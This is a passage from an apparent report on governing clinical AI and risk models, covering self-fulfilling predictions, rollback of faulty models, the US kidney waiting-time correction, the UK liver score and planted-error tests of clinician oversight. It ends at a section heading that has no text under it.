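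A provider that accepts a request to amend a record must make reasonable efforts to inform the people the patient names and anyone else it knows has the information and might rely on it in a way that harms her. But the provider may amend the record by linking a correction to the old entry, so the wrong diagnosis code can stay where software will find it.

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will make errors easier to find. Patients will be able to request corrections online, see who has looked at their data and add information, but not overwrite a clinician's entry. These rights start in March 2029 for patient summaries and prescriptions, and in March 2031 for images, test results and discharge reports.

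None of these laws requires a recipient to revisit decisions it made because of the error. The surgeon could correct the diagnosis and still leave the knee operation postponed. The clinic's notice should therefore ask each recipient to check which decisions relied on the entry and to reply by a set date.

### When a prediction helps to bring about the outcome

Withdrawal of life support cannot be undone once the patient has died, and in the cardiac-arrest example graded earlier, the patient's death seems to confirm the software's prediction. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If this patient would have died anyway, the prediction changed only how she died, but if she would have woken, it led to her death. The hospital's data look the same in both cases.

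A model can even appear to improve because it harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people. The centre builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours, who live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws radiotherapy from the patients it helps.

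Suppose there are two groups of 100 patients. Radiotherapy makes no difference to those with slow-growing tumours, 60 of whom survive six months with or without it. In the other group, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
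| Chance that the model ranks a survivor above a non-survivor | 60% | 71% |

The last row shows a standard measure of how well a model separates patients (ties count as half). It improves because 20 more people in the poor-prognosis group have died. A hospital that monitored only this figure would conclude that the model was doing well.

Checking calibration, or comparing predicted with actual survival rates, would reveal a change here, since the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survived. But staff might respond by retraining the model to predict 20%, which would make the decision to withhold treatment look even more reasonable. Calibration checks can also make a useful model look inaccurate, because a predicted heart attack doesn't happen if doctors act on the warning and prevent it.

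Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved their results for a simple setting with two groups of patients and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. Their main lesson, that hospitals should monitor who gets treated and what happens to them as well as the model's accuracy, probably applies more widely. The best test is a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients.

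### How often the pessimism is wrong

Nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient if treatment had continued, so Elmer, Coppler and colleagues asked experts to estimate it in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (2025). The study covered 1,431 patients at one US centre who had died after a cardiac arrest, 867 of them after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological outlook. The other 564 died of organ failure or another arrest. Three or four experts judged each case independently.

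In 63.8% of cases, at least one expert put the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital at 1% or more. All the experts did so in 15.9%. At a threshold of 10%, the figures fall to 14.2% and about 1.3%. The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic, and their estimates are opinions. Most of these patients probably had very little chance, but the experts often disagreed, which is a reason to distrust a confident prediction.

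Early withdrawal is also a concern. A quarter of the withdrawals for a poor neurological outlook happened within 37 hours of the arrest. Among patients who woke and survived, half took more than 47 hours to wake and a quarter took more than 91. Patients whose treatment stopped early may have been visibly worse, so the two groups are not directly comparable. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of decisions after severe brain injury, reports that the Neurocritical Care Society recommends waiting at least 72 hours. It also mentions patients who survived and recovered well after doctors delayed withdrawal only to allow organ donation.

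Patients who keep receiving treatment provide better evidence. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 people in Germany who were still comatose three days after cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome, 25 were alive with serious disability and 43 had died.

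Single warning signs were sometimes wrong. In the first week, 5 of the 29 tested patients who later did well had no pupil or corneal reflexes. No patient with two or more unfavourable signs within 14 days had a good outcome. That is reassuring, but with at most 33 good outcomes in the study, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 9%. The study also left out patients whose treatment stopped early, and staff knew the test results, which could have affected later care.

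Because nobody can reverse a withdrawal of life support, all the safeguards have to come before it. A prediction should not count until 72 hours have passed and sedation has worn off, and it should never be the only unfavourable sign. The hospital can also offer to continue life support for a trial period. Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, built a system whose options are to continue life support, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it. The trial keeps the decision open, but it means another week of burdensome treatment for a patient who may not have wanted it.

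Their system avoids one source of self-fulfilling data because it learned from the choices 36 Dutch doctors made about 25 hypothetical patients, not from deaths. It estimates what percentage of colleagues would choose each option. But those colleagues may share the same pessimism, so an estimate that only 9% would continue treatment is not evidence about whether the patient will recover.

For models that do learn from real outcomes, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to deaths that earlier predictions may have influenced. This helps only if enough other cases remain. If doctors withdraw treatment from nearly everyone predicted to do badly, the model has almost no evidence to correct its mistakes.

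### Treatment that nobody offered

A patient can also die because a hospital withheld a treatment on the basis of a prediction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), which uses a machine to add oxygen to the blood when the lungs fail. A hospital decides not to offer ECMO to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. The model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival, so she doesn't get ECMO, and she dies.

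Other patients like her also die without receiving ECMO. When the developer retrains the model on these deaths, the predicted survival for such patients falls from 9% to 0%. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save many of them, but the hospital would not find out, because none of them receives it.

When ECMO is not offered, there is no order to cancel or treatment to stop. Liu and Liu note that omissions may produce no event for a monitoring system to detect. The family may not know that ECMO was an option, so they would not think to complain.

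The hospital therefore has to create the event itself. Whenever the model's threshold rules out a treatment, the system should record the patient, the treatment, the prediction and the clinician who agreed. It should also schedule a review while the treatment could still help, which for ECMO may mean within a few hours. The exclusion rule should expire, perhaps after a year, unless someone can justify it with results from hospitals that still treat such patients.

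Even a few exceptions can show that a prediction of 0% survival is wrong, because one survivor is enough to disprove it. If the true survival rate with ECMO has risen to 25% and ten excluded patients receive it, there is a 94% chance that at least one survives. But ECMO machines are scarce, and a machine used for one of these patients may not be free for someone with a better chance. A hospital could make such exceptions when it has a machine to spare, ideally in a multi-hospital trial, and only for patients who would want the treatment after hearing how uncertain it is.

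## Withdrawing a model and repairing its past decisions

Correcting one patient's care does not stop the software that caused the error. Suppose an April update to the skin-lesion tool makes it score photographs from one type of camera too low, and the clinic notices in July. At 200 lesions a week, the new version has assessed about 2,600 people, and some of those whose lesions it labelled "benign" have cancer. The clinic has to stop using the update, go back to a method it trusts and find the affected patients, which it can do quickly only if it prepared before the launch.

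### Preparing to stop before starting

In a silent trial, the tool runs on real patients, but the staff treating them do not see its output. Suppose four of the clinic's 200 weekly lesions are cancers, and the developer promises that the tool finds 95% of them. Over ten weeks, it should miss about two of 40 cancers. The clinic could decide beforehand not to launch the tool if it misses five or more. A tool that performs as promised would fail this test about 5% of the time, while one that misses 20% of cancers would fail 92% of the time.

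After the launch, missed cancers may take months to discover, so the clinic also needs a faster signal. At the error rates used earlier, the tool should flag about 43 of every 200 lesions. A count below 26 would occur by chance less than once in ten years of weekly checks, so a count that low is a reasonable trigger for pausing the tool.

The clinic would miss the April fault if it applied that limit only to the weekly total. If a quarter of the photographs come from the affected camera and the fault hides 60 flags over 13 weeks, the total falls from 43 a week to about 38. If the clinic counted that camera's photographs separately, it would see about 25 flags per 200 photographs and would probably notice the fault by June.

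The clinic should set these limits in advance and name someone on every shift who can pause the tool without calling a meeting. It already stores the software version and threshold with each result. Together with any local settings, these form a version record that will show which patients the April update affected.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test by people other than the developer, on 38,455 hospital stays. The model gave a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than one without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and the 76% to 83% Epic had reported. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays and still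 missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

These figures are not enough to decide whether Michigan should have switched the model off. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, but to do so it raised alerts in nearly 7,000 hospital stays, about 38 for each of those patients. A ward with time to check the alerts might accept that, but one where nurses already ignore alarms probably should not.

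*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model scored from 47% to 83% on the same ranking measure in external tests, so it was useless at some hospitals and fairly good at others.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022, which trains on each hospital's own records, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The first version had used antibiotic orders as a predictor, although doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The last row of the table is derived from the row above it.

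| Range across the four systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a sepsis patient above another patient | 65–84% | 82–92% |
| Share of flagged patients who develop sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |
| Patients flagged to find 60 of every 100 cases | 430–860 | 230–460 |

Version 2 was better at every site, but most of its alerts are still false. The study wasn't designed to show whether version 2 saves lives. It also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because those patients met the criteria within the first hour without a blood count, when the model has no reliable score.

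The threshold score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so rolling back to an old version also means restoring that hospital's old threshold. Each hospital also trains its own copy, so "version 2" doesn't fully identify a model, and the version record needs to include the date of the local training.

After switching, the four systems kept version 1 running silently, which made the comparison possible and is also a good way to keep a rollback ready. Wong and colleagues would ideally have tested both versions silently at once, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. That dependence may also help explain why more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, compared with 95 using version 2. Some may have found that the old model works well for their patients, but hospitals that have never checked have no reason to assume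 it does.

### What a change control plan covers

Every new version can also introduce errors. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission again before it significantly changes a device. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA authorises specified changes in advance, as part of the original application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

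A plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The lesion tool's plan might allow the developer to retrain it for new cameras, provided each new version still finds 95% of the cancers in a fixed set of test photographs. The guidance also covers labelling and quality systems, and explains when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

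A manufacturer can include rollback in the plan's method for implementing updates, but the plan has no separate part for it, so a hospital should ask whether it is included. Restoring an earlier version is often easier to authorise than releasing a new one. Under the FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, a manufacturer generally needs no new clearance if it only returns a device to its most recently cleared specification.

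The statute behind these plans, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, also requires a device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes. There should therefore be an acceptable earlier version at the start, but that version may no longer be acceptable three years later if the clinic has replaced the cameras that produced its training images.

The FDA can require that a plan include notification if the device doesn't work as intended. But the plan governs the product, and none of its three parts requires a hospital to reopen decisions it made with a faulty version.

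### When the fallback has weakened

If no earlier version is safe, the clinic has to return to the procedure it used before the software. For 200 lesions a week at 15 minutes each, that takes 50 hours of dermatologist time per week. A clinic that has dismissed its dermatologists can still switch off the tool, but it has no replacement for it.

The staff who remain may also have lost some skill. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the screen as the doctor examines the bowel. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. That is 60 fewer patients with an adenoma found per 1,000 examined (95%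 confidence interval 16 to 105).

All 19 doctors were experienced, so the drop was not due to a failure to learn the skill. But the study was retrospective, covered only three months on each side and did not randomise anyone, so a change in the patients or the season could account for some of the drop. The result also does not show what happens once AI is withdrawn, because the doctors were still using it for other colonoscopies.

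Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, came closer to testing a withdrawal. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use, and recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
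| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the AI was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from its results before AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss seen in Poland may also disappear once the AI is removed.

That is encouraging, but the study can't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed. The inexperienced group's average start dates for the first and last phases were also about 17 months apart, so ordinary learning could have hidden a decline. The studies also used different measures, since a 5 mm polyp is not always an adenoma.

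A hospital can prepare for a model's withdrawal by having staff do some of their work each week without the software and recording the results separately. Neither study shows how much practice is enough. After a sudden withdrawal, longer appointments or a second reader could help until the hospital knows how well its staff perform without it.

### Finding and telling the patients

After rolling back the tool in July, the lesion clinic uses the version record to find everyone assessed since April, then narrows the list to the 650 people photographed with the affected camera. The tool labelled 570 of them benign.

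If the clinic kept the photographs, it can run the earlier version on all 570. Suppose 60 now score above the 20% threshold. At the tool's usual accuracy, about five of them have cancer. Examining all 60 people would take 15 hours, so the clinic could see them within days. If it deleted the photographs, it would have to call back and examine all 570 people, which would take more than 140 hours, and those with cancer might wait weeks.

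The clinic should phone the 60 and write to the other 510, who have no way of knowing whether the fault affected them. The letter should say what went wrong, what the recheck found and which changes in the mole mean they should come back. Unlike an appeal, this process must not depend on the patient objecting.

### Giving back time on the kidney waiting list

Recalling the lesion patients takes nothing from anyone except some of the dermatologist's time. Repair is harder when the error made people lose their place in a queue. The most complete example is the US correction of waiting times for kidney transplants.

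Doctors estimate kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. From 1999, widely used equations raised the estimate for Black patients by a fixed percentage, on the false assumption that they generally have more muscle. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the increase was 21% in an early equation and 16% in a later one.

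Patients can generally start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below, or once they start dialysis. The 16% increase raised a Black patient's result from 18 to 20.9, so the patient did not qualify. With the 21% increase, the unadjusted result had to fall to 16.5. For a patient losing two points a year, waiting for the unadjusted result to fall from 20 to 16.5 meant a delay of about 1.7 years.

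The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplant lists, banned race-based estimates from 27 July 2022. The ban applied only to future estimates, so the network's board then voted to correct the past too. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* sets out what every kidney programme had to do between 5 January 2023 and 3 January 2024:

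- tell all its candidates, of every race, about the review
- check the records of every Black candidate on its list
- request a correction for everyone affected
- tell candidates whether they were eligible
- confirm in writing that it had done all this

A candidate qualified if a document showed an estimate above 20 with the race adjustment that would have been 20 or less without it, according to OPTN's *FAQs about eGFR waiting time modifications*. A sample letter from the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance (2023) specified the laboratory report the hospital needed so that patients could help look for it.

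*1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2024) records that all 230 active programmes confirmed they had finished. In the first year, 13,528 patients had their waiting time changed. Of these, 2,709 received a kidney from a deceased donor and 158 from a living one. Half of the corrected registrations gained 1.7 years or more, and one gained 21 years.

Corrections continued for newly listed patients. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had gained a total of 51,061 years of waiting time, according to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026), which summarises a study by Khazanchi and colleagues. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that 7,484 of them had received a transplant.

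Many of the 7,484 transplant recipients would eventually have received a kidney without the credit, so Khazanchi and colleagues compared transplant rates with the earlier trend. The rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then declined slowly, in parallel with the rate for everyone else. The rise is good evidence that the policy helped, although another change at about the same time could have contributed.

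### Who the correction missed

Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any credit. Khazanchi told the Associated Press that some may not have lost time to the formula, because they only learned of their disease when their kidneys failed. Others lost time but couldn't prove it. Obayemi and colleagues traced 274 Black candidates whom the network had identified for review at one Chicago centre.

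| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received credit | 109 |
| No qualifying laboratory record available | 104 |
| Already removed from the list | 26 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

Missing records stopped almost as many people as the correction helped. Staff at transplant centres worked evenings and weekends to find test results that were years old, according to the public broadcaster WHYY. Glasgow (2026) reports in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* that credit also varied between centres. The researcher Jesse Schold says that patients with better access to care probably also had better access to old results. The correction may therefore have been least helpful to people who had received the least care.

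The network has since tightened the rules. Programmes must have a written protocol listing the sources they search, and must tell patients the outcome of a request within ten business days of receiving it (Poff, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, 2025). The changes took effect on 10 September 2025 (OPTN, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, 2025). They make it easier to check whether a centre searched properly, but they don't help if a laboratory has deleted the result.

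The rule also covers only people on a waiting list. It does not help people whom doctors never referred because their estimate looked too healthy, or the families of those who died before 2023. Some patients have brought a proposed class action. The United Network for Organ Sharing, the non-profit that has long managed the lists, has asked to be dismissed from it, arguing that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores, according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*. When one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it, each can blame the other, as with SCHUFA's credit scores.

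### Why one patient's correction moves others back

In a simple queue where 100 people a month receive a kidney, a correction that moved one woman from 400th place to 250th would get her a transplant six weeks sooner. Each of the 150 people she passed would move back one place and wait about seven hours longer. Together, they would lose exactly as much time as she gained. A seven-hour delay hardly matters, but someone passed by 100 corrected patients would wait a month longer and could die during that time.

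Real allocation also depends on blood type, tissue matching and distance, so nobody can name the people who waited longer, but national figures give a rough idea of the effect. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compares the two years before and after the July 2022 ban, a period that includes the first 18 months of corrections. Black patients' share of transplants rose from 28.4% to 30.2%, and white patients' share fell from 42.6% to 40.0%. Because total transplants grew from 49,296 to 54,621, white patients still received 845 more than before. If the shares had stayed the same, white patients would have received about 1,420 more than they did, and Black patients about 980 fewer. Other changes, such as who joined the waiting list, also affected these shares.

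Khazanchi and colleagues likewise found no significant change in the transplant rate for other candidates. A growing supply of kidneys makes a repair like this much easier to accept, but the trade-off remains because each kidney can go to only one person.

The correction is still fair to the people who moved back in the queue. They did nothing wrong, but part of their priority came from an error that lowered other patients' priority. Without the correction, the patients harmed by the formula would have borne the whole loss.

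Scarcity makes it harder to give patients the benefit of the doubt when records are missing. The network could have given the median 1.7 years to everyone without records. In Chicago this would have helped up to 104 more people, including some who had lost no time, but other patients would have waited longer. A better compromise might be to accept weaker evidence, such as a series of creatinine results from which doctors could estimate when the patient would have qualified.

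The order of the corrections matters too. Howell's monthly figures show 598 corrections in the first three months of 2023 and 2,320 in June alone. An eligible patient at a slow centre spent months behind equally wronged patients at faster ones. Applying every correction on the same day would have avoided this, but some patients whose corrections were ready in March would have died waiting for the rest. Extra staff for the slow centres would have been better than either approach.

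### The UK liver score

The network could agree on what number the kidney equation should have given. The UK's Transplant Benefit Score for livers is harder to repair because people disagree about whether it is wrong.

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates organs, introduced the score in 2018. The score estimates how long a patient would survive over the next five years with and without the liver on offer, and gives priority to patients with the largest difference. In 2024, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues argued in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the five-year limit disadvantages younger patients.

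Suppose a 30-year-old would live three years without a transplant and 30 with one, while a 65-year-old would live one year without it and 12 with it. The transplant would give the younger patient 27 extra years and the older one 11. But within the five-year limit, the younger patient gains two years and the older one gains four, so the older patient comes first.

The transplant service defends the scheme by arguing that it saves lives overall. In a 2024 paper in the *Journal of Hepatology*, Allen and colleagues, some of them from the service, reported that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years without harming survival after transplant. This is a strong reason not to withdraw the score abruptly, but it doesn't answer the complaint about age, because total deaths can fall while one group does worse. The score's five-year limit can also be defended, since the older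 patient in the example is likely to die sooner and predictions beyond five years are less certain. The score was still in use, with the same limit, when Narayanan and colleagues wrote in November 2024.

If the service lengthened the period, younger patients would move up the list and some older ones would move down. The kidney remedy would not apply directly here, because this ranking depends on predicted benefit and there is no lost waiting time to restore. A new formula would help people still on the list at the next offer, but not those who had died or become too ill for surgery.

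### Repairing the decisions of a learned model

The kidney equation and the liver score are fixed statistical formulas, not machine learning models. This made the kidney repair easier than most hospitals should expect their own to be. One known factor caused the error, always in the same direction, and many old laboratory reports printed the result both with and without that factor. A flaw in a learned model may make some patients' scores too high and others' too low, without the hospital knowing which patients are affected. The hospital then needs the stored inputs and a corrected model to identify them.

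The network's procedure is easier to apply to other cases than its arithmetic. Each centre had to search its whole list by a deadline without waiting for complaints, and the remedy both corrected a number and restored lost priority. A hospital that uses a model to rank patients for a scarce service, such as a pain clinic, can prepare for a similar repair by storing each patient's score and place in the queue every week. If the model turns out to be faulty, staff can then work out when each person should have been seen and start with those who have lost the most time.

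## Testing whether the safeguards work

A hospital can have an override button, a complaints procedure and a rollback plan without knowing whether any of them works. Policies, training records and signatures show only that a safeguard exists. To test a safeguard, the hospital has to take cases in which it should have changed something and count how often it did so in time.

Missed errors are hard to collect from ordinary records because staff can't record an error they didn't notice. The skin-lesion clinic sends home about ten patients a year with an undetected cancer, and it may not learn of these cancers for months. Testers therefore have to create some errors themselves.

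### Planting wrong outputs

In a planted-error test, the hospital mixes outputs it knows are wrong with the ones clinicians normally review, and counts how many of the errors they catch. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests a version of this test, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, to make sure that human review is meaningful.

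The planted errors should resemble the errors the system actually makes. For AI-written discharge documents, the study protocol *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* lists categories such as factual errors, omissions, unsupported content and contradictions. A good share of the planted errors should be omissions. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, explains that these may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing.

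According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, catching errors depends on whether they are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. The hospital should therefore record whether the clinician noticed each planted error, whether she chose the right correction and whether it took effect.

Suppose clinicians catch 42 of 60 planted errors. The detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 80% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). That interval includes the assumed rate of 60% used in the calculations for Utah's renewals, but also rates close to 80%. Measuring the rate to within five percentage points would take about 320 planted errors. If a few clinicians reviewed most of the 60, the true uncertainty is larger, because one person's misses tend to have the same cause.

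The result also depends on which kinds of error the hospital planted. The clinicians might have caught 30 of 32 wrong doses (94%) but only 12 of 28 omissions (43%). If the hospital had planted only wrong doses, the same clinicians would have appeared to catch nearly every error.

Review times help explain the misses. If a proper check takes four minutes and the median review lasted 40 seconds, the hospital probably has a staffing problem.

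The test needs correct outputs as well as wrong ones, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) asked five medical physicists to check 20 automatically generated radiotherapy plans for prostate cancer. In five of the plans, the researchers had entered a wrong dose, a wrong safety margin around the treatment target, or both.

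The physicists caught 80% of the wrong doses and never queried a correct one. Two missed all four wrong margins. The other three caught all four, which would have scored 100% on detection alone, but they also queried between 6 and 14 of the 16 correct margins. They were clearly paying attention but seem to have had no reliable way to check a margin. Some measured it by hand, and one rebuilt it in software that draws margins slightly differently.

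### What a 5% override rate can mean

Planting errors takes work, so a hospital may prefer to use the override rate it already has. The table shows two hypothetical systems with the same rate.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Good system, attentive reviewers | Poor system, passive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 (5%) | 200 (20%) |
| Errors that clinicians catch | 45 (90%) | 40 (20%) |
| Correct outputs that clinicians override | 5 | 10 |
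| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Errors that get through | 5 | 160 |

The poor system lets through 32 times as many errors as the other. A planted-error test would immediately distinguish the two systems, since the attentive reviewers would catch about 54 of 60 planted errors and the passive ones about 12.

Combining the planted-error test with the override log gives an estimate of the number of missed errors. Suppose independent reviewers confirm that clinicians were right to override 45 of 1,000 outputs, and the test gave a detection rate of 70%. The system then made about 45/0.7 = 64 errors, of which clinicians missed about 19. With the interval of 57% to 80% for the detection rate, the number missed could be from 11 to 34. The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

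Independent confirmation matters because clinicians also override correct outputs. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers missed cancers in 45 of 1,760 readings. In 13 of those, AI had correctly flagged the cancer and the reader dismissed it. An override log would count these 13 errors as human interventions.

*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI that extracted quality measures from hospital records. In that study, human error caused nearly half of the discrepancies between the AI and the human reviewers.

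When the hospital audits a sample of cases in which clinicians agreed with the system, it can also ask them why they agreed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a documented reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Documenting a reason for every agreement would take too long on a busy ward, but doing so for one in 50 might be manageable.

Asking clinicians how carefully they check is less useful. In the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians reported verifying 70% of AI-drafted content on average, but their answers could not show whether they were sensibly skimming the safe passages or had become complacent.

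### Live care or simulation

The clearest precedent for planting cases in live care predates today's AI systems. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the routine work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session and missed 12%.

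People missed 12% of cancers in the laboratory and 30% in the clinic. Half of the laboratory cases showed cancer, compared with about 1% in the clinic, and people miss more of what they rarely see. The settings differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But a hospital that relied on the laboratory result would still underestimate how many cancers it was missing.

Radiotherapy shows a similar contrast. *Development and validation of a checklist* cites a study in which physicists found 67% of 113 errors in a set of treatment plans. *Optimizing efficiency and safety in external beam radiotherapy* cites a detection rate of only 38% for errors that a physics check could have caught. The comparison is rough because the two sets of errors may not have been equally hard to detect.

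Live tests are therefore more realistic, but they raise ethical problems. Planting a wrong output for a real patient is unacceptable because the patient could be harmed if nobody catches it. Evans and colleagues avoided this by giving each test case a fictitious name, record number and history, and blocking any official report. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file an abnormal result. The radiologists had all consented in writing, and the hospital's ethics board had approved the study.

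A hospital could copy this by asking staff to consent to a testing programme without telling them which cases are fictitious. It should also promise not to use the results to discipline individuals, or staff will focus on spotting the tests. The hospital must keep the fictitious records out of billing, research data and the data used to retrain the model.

Planted cases also take time away from real patients. Reviewing 60 wrong and 60 correct outputs at four minutes each takes eight hours, and preparing them at half an hour each takes another 60 hours. A clinic that assesses 10,000 lesions a year can spare this time. An emergency department should not use planted cases, because a nurse might leave a sick patient to look for a fictitious one.

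Simulation is better for urgent decisions and for systems not yet used on patients. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* argues for testing message-handling tools in an isolated environment, partly because connecting them to live records early threatens data integrity. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* notes that invented scenarios make large studies affordable, although the doctors in its own study read text descriptions instead of real scans.

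*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients. The software's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe. A simulation that supplied perfect images would not have revealed this variation.

Hospitals can also audit real outputs, without deceiving anyone or inventing patients. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records from 16 clinics in Kenya. The physicians judged that the system had made harmful recommendations in 115 cases. In 67 of these, the clinician's final notes included at least part of the harmful advice. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

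In the other 48 cases, clinicians did not act on the harmful advice, but that doesn't prove they recognised it as harmful. They made no changes in response to the system in 62% of all consultations, so they may have been ignoring its advice whether or not it was good.

Audits take longer as systems improve, because harmful recommendations become rarer. At the Kenyan rate, finding 60 of them would mean reviewing about 770 records, or roughly 130 hours at ten minutes each. If only 0.5% of outputs were harmful, it would take 12,000 records and 2,000 hours. Planting 60 errors takes the same effort however good the system is. A small audit is still worthwhile for checking whether the planted errors resemble real ones.

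### Who challenges, and when the answer arrives

A low number of complaints is as ambiguous as a low override rate. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against judging an objection process by the number of cases alone, since people may not know about it or may fear being disadvantaged if they use it. It recommends also measuring how accessible the process is, how long it takes, how often challenges succeed and how often the same problem recurs, and checking that a different person re-examines the decision.

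The hospital should break these figures down by patient group. Here is an invented example for one year:

| | Fluent in the local language | Need an interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong decisions, estimated from a random sample | 150 | 30 |
| Challenges | 200 | 5 |
| Successful challenges | 60 | 2 |
| Corrections made while they could still help | 45 | 1 |

The procedure corrects 30% of wrong decisions in time for fluent speakers, but only 3% for patients who need an interpreter. A report on success rates alone would miss this gap, because challenges from patients who need an interpreter succeed more often (40%, compared with 30%). As with insurers' denials, the outcomes of people who appeal are weak evidence about everyone else.

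Patients can be grouped by more than language. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* also names disability, digital access, geography and social disadvantage as reasons groups may be underrepresented. In a small group, a single correction changes the percentage a lot, so the hospital may have to combine several years of data.

The hospital can also test access by having someone telephone with a prepared objection. The tester could speak another language or say that she has no internet connection, and time how long a named person takes to accept the case. The hospital should then cancel the case so that it doesn't delay a real review.

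### Timing a takeover

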